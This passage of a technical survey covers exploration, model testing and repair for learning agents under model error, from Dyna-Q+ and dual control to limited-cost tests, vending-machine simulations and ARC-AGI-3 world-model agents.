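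The agent that found the shortcut, Dyna-Q+, keeps a clock for every move in every square. When it practises on its model, it adds a bonus to the predicted reward:

r + κ √τ

Here r is the predicted reward, τ is the number of steps since the agent last made that move in the real maze, and κ is a small constant. The optimistic bonus c/√N from the first section doesn't depend on how long ago the trials were, but Dyna-Q+'s bonus grows with time because older results are less reliable. The bonus is added during planning, so bonuses along a row of neglected squares add up and can draw the agent to a distant part of the maze. If the agent added the bonus only when choosing its next move, the bonus would draw it only to neglected moves available from its current square.

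The cost of the bonus in an unchanged world is easy to estimate for a single move. Suppose that the move is worth g less than the best one. The agent tries it when κ√τ reaches g, which takes (g/κ)² steps. It then loses g, the clock returns to zero, and the cycle begins again. The average loss is

g / (g/κ)² = κ²/g per step

With κ = 0.001 and g = 0.04, the agent tries the move every 1,600 steps and loses 0.000025 per step on average. With κ = 0.002, it tries the move every 400 steps and loses four times as much. The agent loses less overall on moves that look much worse, because it tries them less often, but it also takes longer to notice if they improve.

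Dyna-Q+ keeps losing reward because it never stops exploring. It learned the original path faster than the other agents, but Sutton expected it to fall behind plain Dyna-Q eventually in a world that never changes, and to do far better in one that does. He suggested that the agent might learn κ, the weight on its exploration bonus, from how variable its world is.

### Refitting the model without leaving the path

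Parikh and colleagues prove that it can be worthless for an agent to keep updating its model with fresh data while it exploits. Their example has two actions and no noise. The familiar action always gives the same reward. The other action's reward starts Δ₀ lower but rises by D in each period in which the agent takes the familiar action, as a fishing ground recovers while the boats are elsewhere. The two rewards are equal after the agent has taken the familiar action for T₀ = Δ₀/D periods.

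The agent's simulator dates from before the rise, so the agent takes the familiar action in every period. The best fixed plan switches to the other action once, and over a horizon T it earns more than the agent by at least

D × ((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4

Suppose D is 0.01, Δ₀ is 1, and the horizon is 1,000. The two actions then give the same reward at period 100, and the bound is about 2,030 points. Under the best plan, the agent switches at period 550 and earns 4.5 points more in each of the remaining 451 periods. It waits that long because the reward stops rising once it switches. The bound is about 26 points with a horizon of 200 and about 9,030 with a horizon of 2,000. The regret grows with the square of the horizon because a longer run gives the plan a larger advantage and more periods to collect it.

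The agent loses the same amount whether it refits its model every period or never. Each refit uses only outcomes of the familiar action, which match the model's predictions exactly. The estimate for the other action therefore stays at the simulator's value, and the agent remains locked in to the familiar action.

Parikh and colleagues trace the lock-in to the way the agent fits the model. They assume that the agent estimates each combination of state and action separately, from its own data alone. A model that connects the actions can sometimes escape. Suppose a shop has quiet days and busy days, and knows what each size of order earns on each:

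| Order | Quiet day | Busy day | Average if 20% of days are busy | Average if 60% of days are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 12 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| Large | 4 | 20 | 7.2 | 13.6 |

If the shop places only small orders and its average profit rises from 10.4 to 11.2, it can work out that 60% of days are now busy and that large orders would earn 13.6. If small orders sold out every day and earned 10 on both quiet and busy days, the average would stay at 10 however demand changed, and the shop would learn nothing about the change. Parikh and colleagues call the first kind of drift visible and the second invisible. In their account, drift is visible exactly when no two mixtures of quiet and busy days give the same average rewards for the actions in use.

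That condition assumes the figures in the "quiet" and "busy" columns are correct. A shop with wrong figures would reach the wrong conclusion about large orders just as confidently.

### When caution stops the learning

So far the agent has at least learned about its own path. A cautious agent may not manage even that. Control engineers have studied this since the 1960s under the name of dual control, in which every action both steers a system and produces information about it. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with the simplest possible system:

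next state = state + b × action + noise

The controller wants to keep the state at zero. It doesn't know the gain b, which determines how strongly the system responds, and its belief about b has mean μ and variance v. The noise has variance 1. If the controller cares only about the next step, and control effort is free, the action that minimises the expected squared state is

action = −μ × state / (μ² + v)

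Suppose the state is 1 and μ is 1. A controller that is certain of the gain applies −1, which should bring the state to zero. If v is 9, the formula gives −0.1, which is sensible for a single step. The expected squared state is 1.9 after an action of −0.1 and 2 after no action. It is 10 after an action of −1, because the gain might be 4 or even negative.

The small action also produces very little information. After an action u, the new variance is v/(1 + u²v). An action of −0.1 reduces the variance from 9 to about 8.3, while an action of −1 would have reduced it to 0.9. As v increases, the controller acts less and therefore learns less, and both the action and the amount learned shrink towards zero. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

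How slowly the cautious controller learns depends on the starting variance and on whether the system drifts. If the state and the estimated gain both stayed at 1, the controller would need about 16 steps to reach the variance that one full action achieves, or more than 100 steps if the variance started at 99. If the designers allow for drift by adding 1 to the variance at every step, the variance rises without limit while the state stays at 1, because the controller always removes less than 1 per step. Its action then shrinks toward zero.

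In practice the neglected state won't stay at 1. With a variance of 9, the controller takes an action of −1 when the state reaches 10, and it learns a lot at once. But by then the system is ten times as far from the target as it was at 1.

A controller that plans further ahead avoids this. When Klenske and Hennig computed the best first action for a two-step plan, the expected cost was lowest for actions on either side of zero, because a push in either direction helps reveal the gain.

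An agent that responds to distrust of its model by making all of its actions smaller weakens the signals it needs to repair the model, so doing less when in doubt is a less safe fallback than it sounds. A fallback that keeps acting at normal strength, on a path with a good record, avoids this problem.

### Wrong beliefs that fit all the data

A seller knows that it sells ten items a day at a price of 5, but not how many daily sales it would lose for each unit it adds to the price. If it thinks it would lose two, its best price is 5, for revenue of 50 a day. So it keeps charging 5 and sells ten a day, as predicted. If it would actually lose only one, the best price is 7.5 and the revenue would be 56.25. The seller will never find this out, because it would sell ten a day at 5 in either case.

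Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study agents that always act as if their latest estimate were correct. They prove that such an agent's estimates can converge, with positive probability, to a wrong value at which its actions reveal nothing more, as with the seller's price of 5. They call this incomplete learning. Small random changes in the agent's actions let it resume learning, but they show that similar fluctuations in the unknown parameter may not. For changes in the parameter to have this effect, it has to drift away from the uninformative value faster than a critical rate.

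They also found that an agent can avoid incomplete learning without deliberate exploration, in both static and slowly changing worlds, if it forgets old data and estimates the parameter from a recent window of suitable length. A plausible reason is that an estimate from few observations keeps moving, and the agent's actions move with it. This remedy depends on a single unknown linking all of the actions, as it does for the seller, who learns something about every other price by changing the current one slightly. It doesn't help the robot, because forgetting canal trips teaches it nothing about the lane.

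The term "incomplete learning" comes from the economist Michael Rothschild. As Keskin and Zeevi recount, he found in 1974 that an agent that plans optimally may not end up with the best action. This can happen to the robot. A trip down the lane loses 4 points on average and has an expected gain of 0.8 points on every later day. If the robot discounts each day by a factor of 0.8, those gains add up to only 3.2 points, so it should never make the trip. There is then a one in five chance that it will use the worse route forever. Even if it does, it made the right decision given what it knew, so incomplete learning is not always a fault that designers should remove.

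Game theorists have a matching idea, the self-confirming equilibrium, in which every player does what is best given beliefs that the results of their own play cannot contradict. Formenti's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits the idea to Battigalli (1987) and to Fudenberg and Levine (1993). The seller is in such an equilibrium, and so is the manager who was certain of their own ability and ended up expecting exactly the poor output they got. The pricing firm that locked in to one price is not, although its case is also called "self-confirming". It expected to sell 6 units at a price of 6 and sold 4.5, so a detector would have flagged the error. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of such equilibria. A camera at the entrance to the lane would give the robot the feedback it needs.

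#### Which problems are safe for an agent that only exploits

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) show exactly when pure exploitation finds the best action, for agents with a finite set of possible worlds that includes the true one. The answer depends on what they call decoys, which are possible worlds whose best action is not the best in reality but yields exactly the reward that world predicts. For the seller, the world where raising the price by one unit loses 2 sales is a decoy.

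If there is no decoy, the agent's regret grows only with the logarithm of time, because each bad action's true average reward rules out every world in which that action would be best. This happens, for instance, when two actions have average rewards that add up to a known total, since trying either one reveals the other's average. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each action, there is a positive probability that it takes the decoy's best action forever. That probability may be very small. Slivkins and colleagues' lower bound on it shrinks exponentially with the number of actions.

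Most standard problems have decoys, and Slivkins and colleagues find that exploitation alone fails in almost all cases when rewards are a linear or polynomial function of the action, or just change smoothly with it. Exploitation alone does better when the context varies from round to round. If rewards are linear and the contexts are diverse enough, the agent takes different actions as the context changes and learns without deliberately exploring.

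The theorem assumes that the true world is on the agent's list, so it describes a best case for an agent with a distrusted model.

#### Competing models

The repair in step 3 usually means comparing the old model with a new candidate. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, analyses an agent that uses one model at a time and switches to a rival when the observed outcomes are more probable under the rival by more than a set factor, such as 10. Ba asks which wrong models the agent can keep using whatever rival it compares them with, including the true model.

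A wrong model can survive against rival models if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model has some chance of reaching and never leaving. The agent must also start with beliefs close to that equilibrium. If its beliefs are spread more widely, Ba shows how to construct a rival that is certain to displace the model. In the seller's case, both models assign the same probability to each day's sales at a price of 5, so the ratio between those probabilities stays at exactly 1 and never reaches 10.

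Ba applies this to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market, so nothing that happens to their savings contradicts their view of shares. Extreme optimists buy shares and gradually learn what the market is like. Pessimism is therefore more likely to last, as in Sutton's mazes. Giving the agent more candidate models doesn't solve this problem. If it can consider any number of rival models at once, one will probably fit the noise and may replace even the true model.

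Step 4 of the exploit-until-repaired policy has a serious weakness. The seller's wrong model already fits every recorded outcome, so it counts as repaired.

#### What a hidden error can cost

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures the loss for a simulated online florist. The florist can pay a search engine for clicks but doesn't know how the number of clicks depends on its bid. Some customers arrive even when it doesn't bid, so a florist that never bids still makes sales and sees nothing wrong.

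In one experiment, clicks responded strongly to bids, but the florist initially gave this only a 2% probability. A version that planned with its best estimates never bid, and every season it lost more than half of the revenue a fully informed florist would have earned. A version that used Thompson sampling once per season placed its first bid after 50 seasons on average, because it had a 2% chance of bidding each season and could not update its belief until it bid. A version that sampled a new candidate market every period needed about three seasons to place its first bid.

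### When the fallback itself is bad

A fallback can be bad from the start or become bad while the agent relies on it. The blocking maze shows the second case. If the agents had used the short path as a fixed fallback whenever their model was in doubt, they would have been stuck when it closed. The closure would have contradicted the model and triggered the fallback, which would have sent them back to the barrier.

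If an agent's fallback policy has a measured record, the agent can at least detect when the policy starts doing worse. For example, if a route that has earned 20 points a day starts earning 5, the agent can apply the same drift tests it uses for any other action. It can then switch to the policy with the next-best record. If it has no other policy on record, it has to decide whether to keep exploiting a bad one.

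In the previous section's example of the break-even rule, the known action earned 0.5 points a step, and the limit on the probability of model error was 0.17 with 20 steps left and a permanent failure. With a known action that earns only 0.1 points a step and everything else the same, the trial is worth 4.8 points if the model is right, and a permanent failure loses only the 2 points the known action would have earned. The limit rises to 4.8/6.8, or about 0.71.

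A threshold that was right for a good fallback is far too strict for a bad one. If designers set it once, when the fallback was working well, the agent will stay on a failing policy long after the evidence favours trying something else. The calculation includes only lost reward, though. If a failure could injure somebody, L doesn't shrink just because the agent's own prospects have got worse.

### When exploiting only is right

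An agent loses nothing by exploiting if its model is correct. Parikh and colleagues prove that, when outcomes follow the simulator exactly, no strategy earns more on average than the simulator's best policy, however it uses its history, because trials can only confirm what the simulator already contains. A correct model in this sense has no unknown parameters. The robot that was unsure whether stalls crowd the lane on 20% or 70% of days had a model of the right form, but a trial was still worth about 75 points. The theorem does cover false alarms, in which a run of bad luck makes an exact model look wrong. An agent that then stops exploring and falls back on that model's best policy loses nothing on average.

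A small drift or a short horizon also favours exploitation. Parikh and colleagues show that the loss from following the simulator's best policy is at most proportional to the drift per period, and that this bound grows with the horizon. In their two-action example, an agent that stops by period 100 loses nothing.

Exploitation is also enough when the error is visible and the drift has ended. For example, the shop with quiet and busy days will reach the right order without exploring. While the drift continues, the agent lags behind it.

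Some tasks vary so much that exploiting also explores. Mohammadi's florist adjusts its bid and discounts as its stock runs down, so its normal plans test many settings. In a strong market, where these plans kept producing useful data, the version that used its best estimates had a regret of $11 over 500 seasons, and the version that sampled in every period had $25. But averaged over all the markets, the best-estimate version had a regret of $74 and the sampling version about $34. On those figures, the sampling version is the better choice for an operator who can't tell which kind of market it is in.

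An agent often can't tell from its own record whether one of these conditions holds. The seller's record would be the same if 5 were the best price. The seller could find out by charging 6 for a few days. If each increase of 1 in the price loses 2 sales a day, it will sell about eight items a day and take in 48 instead of 50. If each increase loses only 1 sale, it will sell about nine, take in 54, and learn that the best price is 7.5.

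## Testing the model at a limited cost

The seller who charges 6 instead of 5 for a few days is running a test, a deliberate, limited departure from the current policy to check the model. The seller decides in advance how many days the test will last, and loses 2 a day in revenue if the model is right. An agent can run tests like this while it has suspended exploration.

### How testing differs from exploring

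An agent that explores through its model relies on it to show where reward may lie, while an agent that tests its model looks for places where the model may be wrong, even if the model predicts no worthwhile reward there.

The robot has made seven trips down the lane and met stalls on the last five. Its model contains a single crowding rate, now estimated at 5/7, or 71%. At that rate the lane is worth about 14 points, so a robot that relies on this model to guide its exploration will mostly keep to the canal. The designers think either that the stalls came for a festival week, after which the rate returns to 20%, or that the rate has risen permanently to 70%. Five more trips after the festival week would usually show which is right. If the designers conclude that the rise is permanent when stalls crowd the lane on at least three of those trips, they will be right 84% of the time if it is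 permanent and 94% of the time if it is not. The test loses 30 points on average if the rise is permanent, and gains 20 if the rate has returned to 20%.

Repairing the model often requires a test because the fallback does not produce the data needed to distinguish the rival explanations. Refitting the model to the fallback's results leaves a hidden error in place, which is the lock-in described in the previous section. Exploration would produce new data, but the agent would use the doubtful model to choose where to look, and nothing would limit the loss.

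Parikh and colleagues build this contrast into their framework, where one operator runs many units, such as shops, in parallel. Before a test, the operator chooses the units, the days and the actions to try. The operator assigns the actions to the chosen units at random, and all other units stay on the current policy. In exploration, any unit may depart from the policy on any day, and there is no end date.

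Random assignment makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose a large order earns 20 a day in half of a chain's shops and 4 in the other half, for an average of 12, and nobody has recorded which shops are which. An exploring strategy learns to favour shops with good results. If it places 90% of its large orders in the better shops and 10% in the others, its large orders earn an average of 18.4. Dividing each result by the probability of the assignment that produced it would correct the figure, but only if those probabilities are known and above zero for every shop. Assigning large orders by coin toss gives an average of 12 without any correction.

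The operator can also predict how much reward a test will lose by using the current model to simulate the remaining horizon with and without it. The operator then runs tests only while their total predicted loss stays within a budget. The prediction can be wrong because it comes from the model being tested. Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected real loss exceeds the predicted loss by at most the number of tested units times a constant that grows in proportion to the model's errors about the states and actions involved. If the model predicts that a large order will lose 2.8 a day per shop and it really loses 4.3, a one-day test in ten shops loses 43 instead of 28. With the same error, a chain of 1,000 shops could lose 1,500 a day more than predicted if all of them were exploring.

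### The price of finding a hidden change

Two worlds can differ only in what happens after actions the agent's current policy never takes. If its model is right in one and wrong in the other, the agent can't tell from its record which world it is in until it takes one of those actions.

Parikh and colleagues turn this into a theorem about cost. Let c be the least that one departure into the doubtful region loses when nothing has changed, and let N be the expected number of such departures in the unchanged world. Then

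chance of a true alarm − chance of a false alarm ≤ N

loss when nothing has changed ≥ c × N

The first inequality holds because the two records can differ only if the agent departs at least once, and the probability of that is at most N. The second holds because the agent loses at least c each time it departs.

Together they show that a limit on the loss also limits what the agent can detect. If the operator reviews the model k times and allows a loss of at most C at each review, N is at most kC/c, where c is the loss per departure. With ten reviews, a limit of 0.5 at each and a loss of 50 per departure, N is at most 0.1, so the tests add at most 0.1 to the probability of detection. A detector that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would then find a hidden change at most 15% of the time.

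The operator can also choose the error rates first and then calculate the loss. Finding a change 80% of the time with 5% false alarms requires an N of at least 0.75, and therefore an expected loss of at least 37.5 when nothing is wrong. If the change could be in any one of 20 separate actions that each lose 50 per trial, the minimum expected loss is 750. A model that connects the actions lowers this minimum because trying one action gives information about the others, as with the seller's prices.

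These figures are minimum losses, because the bound treats a single departure as conclusive, and noisy results require more than one. A budget for each review limits the total loss only if somebody also limits the number of reviews. After 1,000 reviews at 0.5 each, the operator could have lost 500 over ten departures. Handing control to a mentor, as Mentee does, can make the departures safer but doesn't remove the need for them.

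### When a test is worth its price

In the earlier shop example, small orders earn 10 a day whether or not the day is busy, so the shop cannot detect a rise in demand. Large orders would earn an average of 7.2 a day if 20% of days are busy and 13.6 if 60% are.

Suppose a chain has 100 such shops, each busy or quiet independently of the others. For one day, it places large orders in ten shops chosen at random, and it will switch every shop to large orders if at least four of the ten are busy. If demand has risen, the chain has a 95% chance of switching, which earns it 360 more on each later day. If demand hasn't changed, the test loses 28 on average, and there is a 12% chance that the chain switches by mistake and loses a further 280 a day. That mistake will probably last only one day, because all 100 shops then report how their large orders sold. The expected cost if demand hasn't changed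 is therefore about 62. If 30 days remain after the test, the test is worth running when there is more than a 0.6% chance that demand has risen.

The test pays so well because 100 shops use what ten of them learned. Parikh and colleagues prove a general version for units that share the same pattern of demand. If demand has stopped shifting and the current record leaves the best action undetermined, a test that reveals it gains roughly

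number of units × days left × daily advantage of the better action

less a fixed amount per unit.

A test can also be worth running when the record would eventually reveal the best action. If demand keeps changing, a model refitted to past sales lags behind. If a test lets the chain switch 20 days sooner, and the better action earns 3.6 more per shop per day, the test is worth about 7,200, minus allowances for continuing drift and for the switch itself.

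If the record already shows which action is best, as it did for the shop whose small orders earned slightly more on busy days, the test costs the operator money without improving the choice.

All these results assume that the operator knows what each order earns on each kind of day. A test can show that this assumption is false, for example if large orders turn out to earn 9 on every day, but the theorem does not include the value of that discovery.

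### A fleet of vending machines

Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines for 1,024 days. The machines stood in nine zones, and each day the operator chose one of six order sizes for each machine. Demand at a machine could be low, medium or high, but the operator never saw which. The original policy came from a simulator with the old mix of demand. In the changed worlds, the mix in some zones shifted to a new one, and half of the change took between two and about 230 days.

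They compared four ways of gathering data, all measured against the original policy:

- Passive recalibration re-estimated the mix of demand every day from ordinary sales, and the operator never departed from the policy that followed.
- An upper-confidence-bound strategy gave its usual bonus to order sizes with little recent data.
- Thompson sampling drew a new table of profits every day.
- The testing strategy recalibrated daily and also ran one-day tests every 28 days, within a budget.

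The hardest case combined a shift in all nine zones, costly unsold stock, and increases in demand that ordinary orders were too small to reveal directly. Across the five speeds of change, the median gain over the original policy was 72% for the tests, 51% for passive recalibration, 50% for Thompson sampling and 35% for upper confidence bounds.

Tests and recalibration were closer than the medians suggest. Tests led by 21% at one moderate speed, by 10% at a slower one and by at most 5% at the other three. Recalibration did well because it used the known relationship between profits and demand to infer much of the shift from ordinary sales. Where it did worse, it was mostly because it lagged behind the shift. Thompson sampling did best at the two slowest speeds.

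The strategies differed far more when demand had not changed and mistakes were costly. Upper confidence bounds earned 16% to 30% less than the original policy, and Thompson sampling earned 87% to 96% less. The tests cost about 2% relative to recalibration at all but one of the speed settings, close to their simulated cost of 1.4% to 1.8%. Parikh and colleagues also gave each strategy a starting balance of 30 days' profit and a daily fee, and declared it bankrupt after ten consecutive days in debt. The exploring strategies went bankrupt most often.

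The set-up favored testing in some ways. Parikh and colleagues chose the testing strategy's settings separately for each combination of narrow or broad shifts and minor or serious mistakes, using nine of the 25 simulated worlds in each. The exploring strategies kept a single setting throughout, and the upper-confidence-bound strategy had been tuned where mistakes were minor. A better-tuned explorer might lose much less than 87% when nothing has changed, but it would still have no limit on its loss.

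The testing strategy ranked possible tests by the gain that the model predicted from each. In the hardest case, drawing tests at random from the same list did as well. When nothing had changed, the random tests spent and lost more than the ranked ones in the full fleet, although not in a smaller fleet of 27 machines. The model was still useful for estimating what the operator would give up to run a test and for deciding whether to run any. A plausible reason is that the model predicts this sacrifice fairly well, whereas the gain depends on the part of the model that is in doubt.

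Testing was not worth its price in several of the simulated worlds:

- When mistakes were cheap, the original policy already stocked the machines nearly full. No strategy gained more than 1% from a narrow shift, and the best gained about 3% from a broad one.
- When mistakes were costly but the shift reached only two zones, recalibration found the better orders on its own. It gained 12% to 18% in the hidden cases at all but the slowest speed, while both exploring strategies did worse than the original policy.
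- When the shift reversed every 256 days, the lead of tests over recalibration in a fleet of 27 machines dropped to 2%, because the benefit of each discovery soon expired.

### Repairing a program from counterexamples

The vending-machine simulator had the right structure but the wrong mix of demand. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unstated rules, an agent often has the structure wrong as well. OPINE-World, a system by Courtis and colleagues, shows how an agent that can rewrite its whole model can combine testing with repair.

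One of the games shows a board with answer squares and goal squares. Clicking an answer square moves its colour one step along a fixed sequence, and the goal squares show which colours the answer squares must have. The agent knows only that it can click on any of 4,096 positions. Suppose that after a few levels its program predicts, correctly so far, that a click changes only the clicked square. On a later level, a click also changes some neighbouring squares. OPINE-World would then proceed as follows:

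1. The agent makes the next click in its plan. The program predicts one change and the screen shows three, so the agent abandons the plan.
2. It spends a short run of moves collecting related counterexamples, for instance by clicking other squares to see which of their neighbours change.
3. The language model rewrites the program. The new version must reproduce every recorded move, including those from earlier levels.
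4. If it does, the agent may plan with it again. It pursues the goal if the program finds a winning sequence, and otherwise explores something uncertain.

A program that fails the check in step 3 is not allowed to exploit or explore. This rule is stricter than the exploit-until-repaired policy because an agent in an unfamiliar game has no proven fallback to use during the repair.

Several counterexamples are better than one because a single counterexample can usually be explained by many different rules. If one click changes three squares, the rule could be that every click changes the neighbouring squares, that only clicks on this level do, or that only clicks on squares with a certain mark do. The earlier levels rule out the first rule, and a few more clicks decide between the other two.

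A program that reproduces the whole record can still be wrong about anything the agent has not tried. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing about objects the agent has never visited. They address this with an uncertainty layer, the system's tally of how each type of object has responded to each action. The games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object gives different results, the agent's description is missing some distinction. The system looks for a feature that separates the results, such as the mark on the squares, and then gives each remaining group a priority:

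1 − (count of the commonest result) / (1 + number of trials)

An action the agent has never tried scores 1, and one it has tried once scores 0.5. Nine trials with the same result give 0.1, and ten trials split six to four give 0.45. The agent uses these scores as priorities whether or not the program predicts a reward there.

Without the uncertainty layer, the system's score on the 25 public games dropped from 78.4% to 58.2%, and it completed 12 games instead of 20. This version tended to repeat familiar sequences without testing an interaction it needed, and in one game it never properly learned what a button did. Replacing the layer with occasional random moves did not provide the missing evidence and often disrupted plans that would have worked. The layer sometimes made the agent investigate things irrelevant to the goal, but Courtis and colleagues point out that an agent often cannot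 tell in advance which things are irrelevant.

Comparing the system's score with the language model's 1.5% alone may overstate the system's contribution. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists the same 1.5% for Opus 4.8 among scores from the benchmark's standard tests, which use different games from the public ones. The 20-point loss is better evidence because both versions played the same games with the same language model.

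### Pursuing a goal as a test

An agent can also test its model while following its plan, which Courtis and colleagues call goal-directed falsification. If the program predicts that 12 moves will complete a level, the agent makes them one at a time and compares each result with the prediction. If all 12 predictions hold, the agent has completed the level and the test has taken no extra moves. If the seventh fails, the agent has used seven moves and found an error on its planned route.

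*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early agent that works in much the same way. It runs each plan in a Python program and in the real game side by side, and a separate tool stops the plan at the first frame where the two differ. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%.

Extra tests can lower an agent's score on the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is a human player's move count divided by the agent's, squared and capped at 100%. The human count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 20 moves, an agent that solves the level in 20 moves and uses ten more on tests scores (20/30)², or 44%. An agent that can solve it in 12 moves can use eight more on tests without lowering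 its score.

Skipping a test can lower an agent's score more than running it would. An agent that misses a rule on the second level may be unable to complete the third, and it then scores nothing on that level or any later one. OPINE-World's lead over the strongest rival that Courtis and colleagues tested came mainly from completing more levels, rather than from using fewer moves on the levels both completed.

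Pursuing a goal tests the model only along the planned route. If the program omits the button that opens a door, no plan will include pressing it, and every prediction may come true while the agent remains stuck. Sutton's agents had the same problem with a shortcut missing from their model. OPINE-World therefore needs the uncertainty layer most when the agent can't use the program to find a route to a reward.

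### Do agents need an explicit model and a checker?

OPINE-World combines several ideas, so its overall score can't show which of them matter. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, took a similar agent apart. The simplest version kept only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a runnable program, and the third received repeated prompts to simplify that program. The fourth had to simplify too, and it also received tools to check the program against every recorded frame. All four could write short pieces of code whenever they wanted. The table gives their scores on the 25 public games, as percentages:

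| Language model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with the checker came first every time, by 0.6 to 6.8 points. But it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the version with a written description. Having to maintain a program without checking it helped in only one of the four settings. The choice of language model and the amount of reasoning often mattered more than any of these features.

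With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, the checking agent and the agent with only a written description both completed all 183 levels. The checking agent scored 98.8% and used 7,758 moves, while the other scored 96.0% and used 10,111. The human players used 17,135. So checking was not necessary to finish the games, but it saved moves, which matters more when each move takes a lot of time or money. Each agent played each game only once, and the model came out after the games became public, so the games may have been in its training data.

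More recent models do well on games outside the public set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports scores of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and planned with them, without being given a modelling system like OPINE-World.

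The latest standings are from 4 December 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports them:

| Language model | Standard set-up | With software that preserves its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

When the benchmark came out in March, every leading model scored below 1%. Tufa Labs took first place in a separate contest for programs that can run offline, scoring 72.56%.

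These scores suggest that a strong agent can build and repair a model of the game without special software, as long as it keeps what it has learned. In the standard set-up, an agent carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when it lost its reasoning after each move and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and summarised older material. OPINE-World's record of every move serves a similar purpose. OPINE-World also keeps written notes of explanations that the evidence cannot yet decide between. When Courtis and colleagues removed these notes, the system needed more moves and more rewrites in early learning.

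In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether such agents should predict results when real ones are available. They study agents that search the web, use a command line and write software. The output of a search or a program is hard to predict but easy to obtain, so their model instead labels each proposed action before the agent takes it. An action is critical if it is needed for the solution, exploratory if it would reduce uncertainty, and noisy if it would achieve little. The agent takes critical and exploratory actions as proposed, and the model replaces noisy ones. Over six benchmarks, this raised average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 points compared with the best alternative.

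This result is consistent with the vending machine results, where nobody gained much from testing when mistakes had minor consequences. Predicting an error message helps little if the agent can run the program and read the message. Predictions help more when a trial uses up stock or moves, or could damage a robot. Sun and colleagues' model also makes a fair number of mistakes. It scored 70.5% on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken labels, so an agent that used it to screen tests would sometimes discard a useful one.

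Checking a program against the record does not help an agent that is asking the wrong question. In one of Rodionov's runs, the checking agent scored 4.8% on a game where the agent with only a written description scored 90.6%. In another, which he had to discard after a computer restarted, it made 1,008 moves on a level that took the human player 61. He later added a prompt for agents that had used more than 50 further moves on a level and then lost. It told them to identify the evidence they had overlooked and to form a new hypothesis and a different plan. The score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, but he had also made the game software faster, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase. A long run of moves without progress was enough to trigger the prompt, even if no prediction had failed.

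## How exploration resumes after contradictions fade

An agent that has suspended exploration needs a rule for starting again. Contradictions can stop because somebody has repaired the model, or because the agent no longer goes where the model fails, so waiting for them to stop is not a reliable rule.

### Repair and avoidance

Suppose an agent keeps a running mismatch rate. After every step, it multiplies the old rate by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the model's prediction was wrong. The agent stops exploring when the rate is 0.3 and may resume once it falls below 0.1. Since 0.3 × 0.9¹¹ is 0.094, 11 correct predictions in a row would let it resume. The delivery robot could make these predictions on 11 trips along the canal, then return to the lane with the same model that failed there.

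Thirty correct predictions in a row on the lane itself would be much stronger evidence. A model that was wrong there 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of getting all 30 right, so the designers could say with 95% confidence that its error rate on the lane is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 correct retests in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If one of the 30 retests fails, the limit rises to 15%.

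The agent has to retest the repaired model on new trips. The repair made the model agree with the recorded contradictions, so that agreement is only weak evidence that the repair was right.

The designers could also keep a separate mismatch rate for each region and update it only when the agent goes there. Canal trips would then leave the lane's rate at 0.3, so some other rule would have to send the agent back to the lane before that rate could fall.

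### Restarting after a detected change

One such rule is to take every action now and then, whatever the agent thinks of it. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, build this into an algorithm called GLR-klUCB. It handles bandit problems in which the average rewards stay constant for a while and then jump. It works as follows:

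1. In most rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate. This is the largest average reward q for which n × kl(m, q) stays under a slowly growing limit, where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action and m is its average reward so far. If the limit is 6.9, an action that has paid off half the time has an estimate of 0.85 after 20 trials and 0.63 after 200.
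2. At fixed intervals, the agent ignores these estimates and takes every action once in turn. This is the forced exploration.
3. After each result, it runs the generalised likelihood-ratio test, the one that DARLING also uses, on the record of the action it has just taken.
4. If the test raises an alarm, the agent erases data and starts learning again. A local restart erases the record of that one action, and a global restart erases the records of all of them.

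An action with an empty record has the highest possible estimate, so the agent tries it immediately. An alarm therefore starts exploration here, whereas it stops exploration under the exploit-until-repaired policy. Starting exploration makes sense for a bandit because a bad action loses one round's reward, and because the model is only a table of averages, so erasing it removes everything that could be out of date.

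The share of rounds that the agent spends on forced exploration is

α_k = α₀ √(k A ln T / T)

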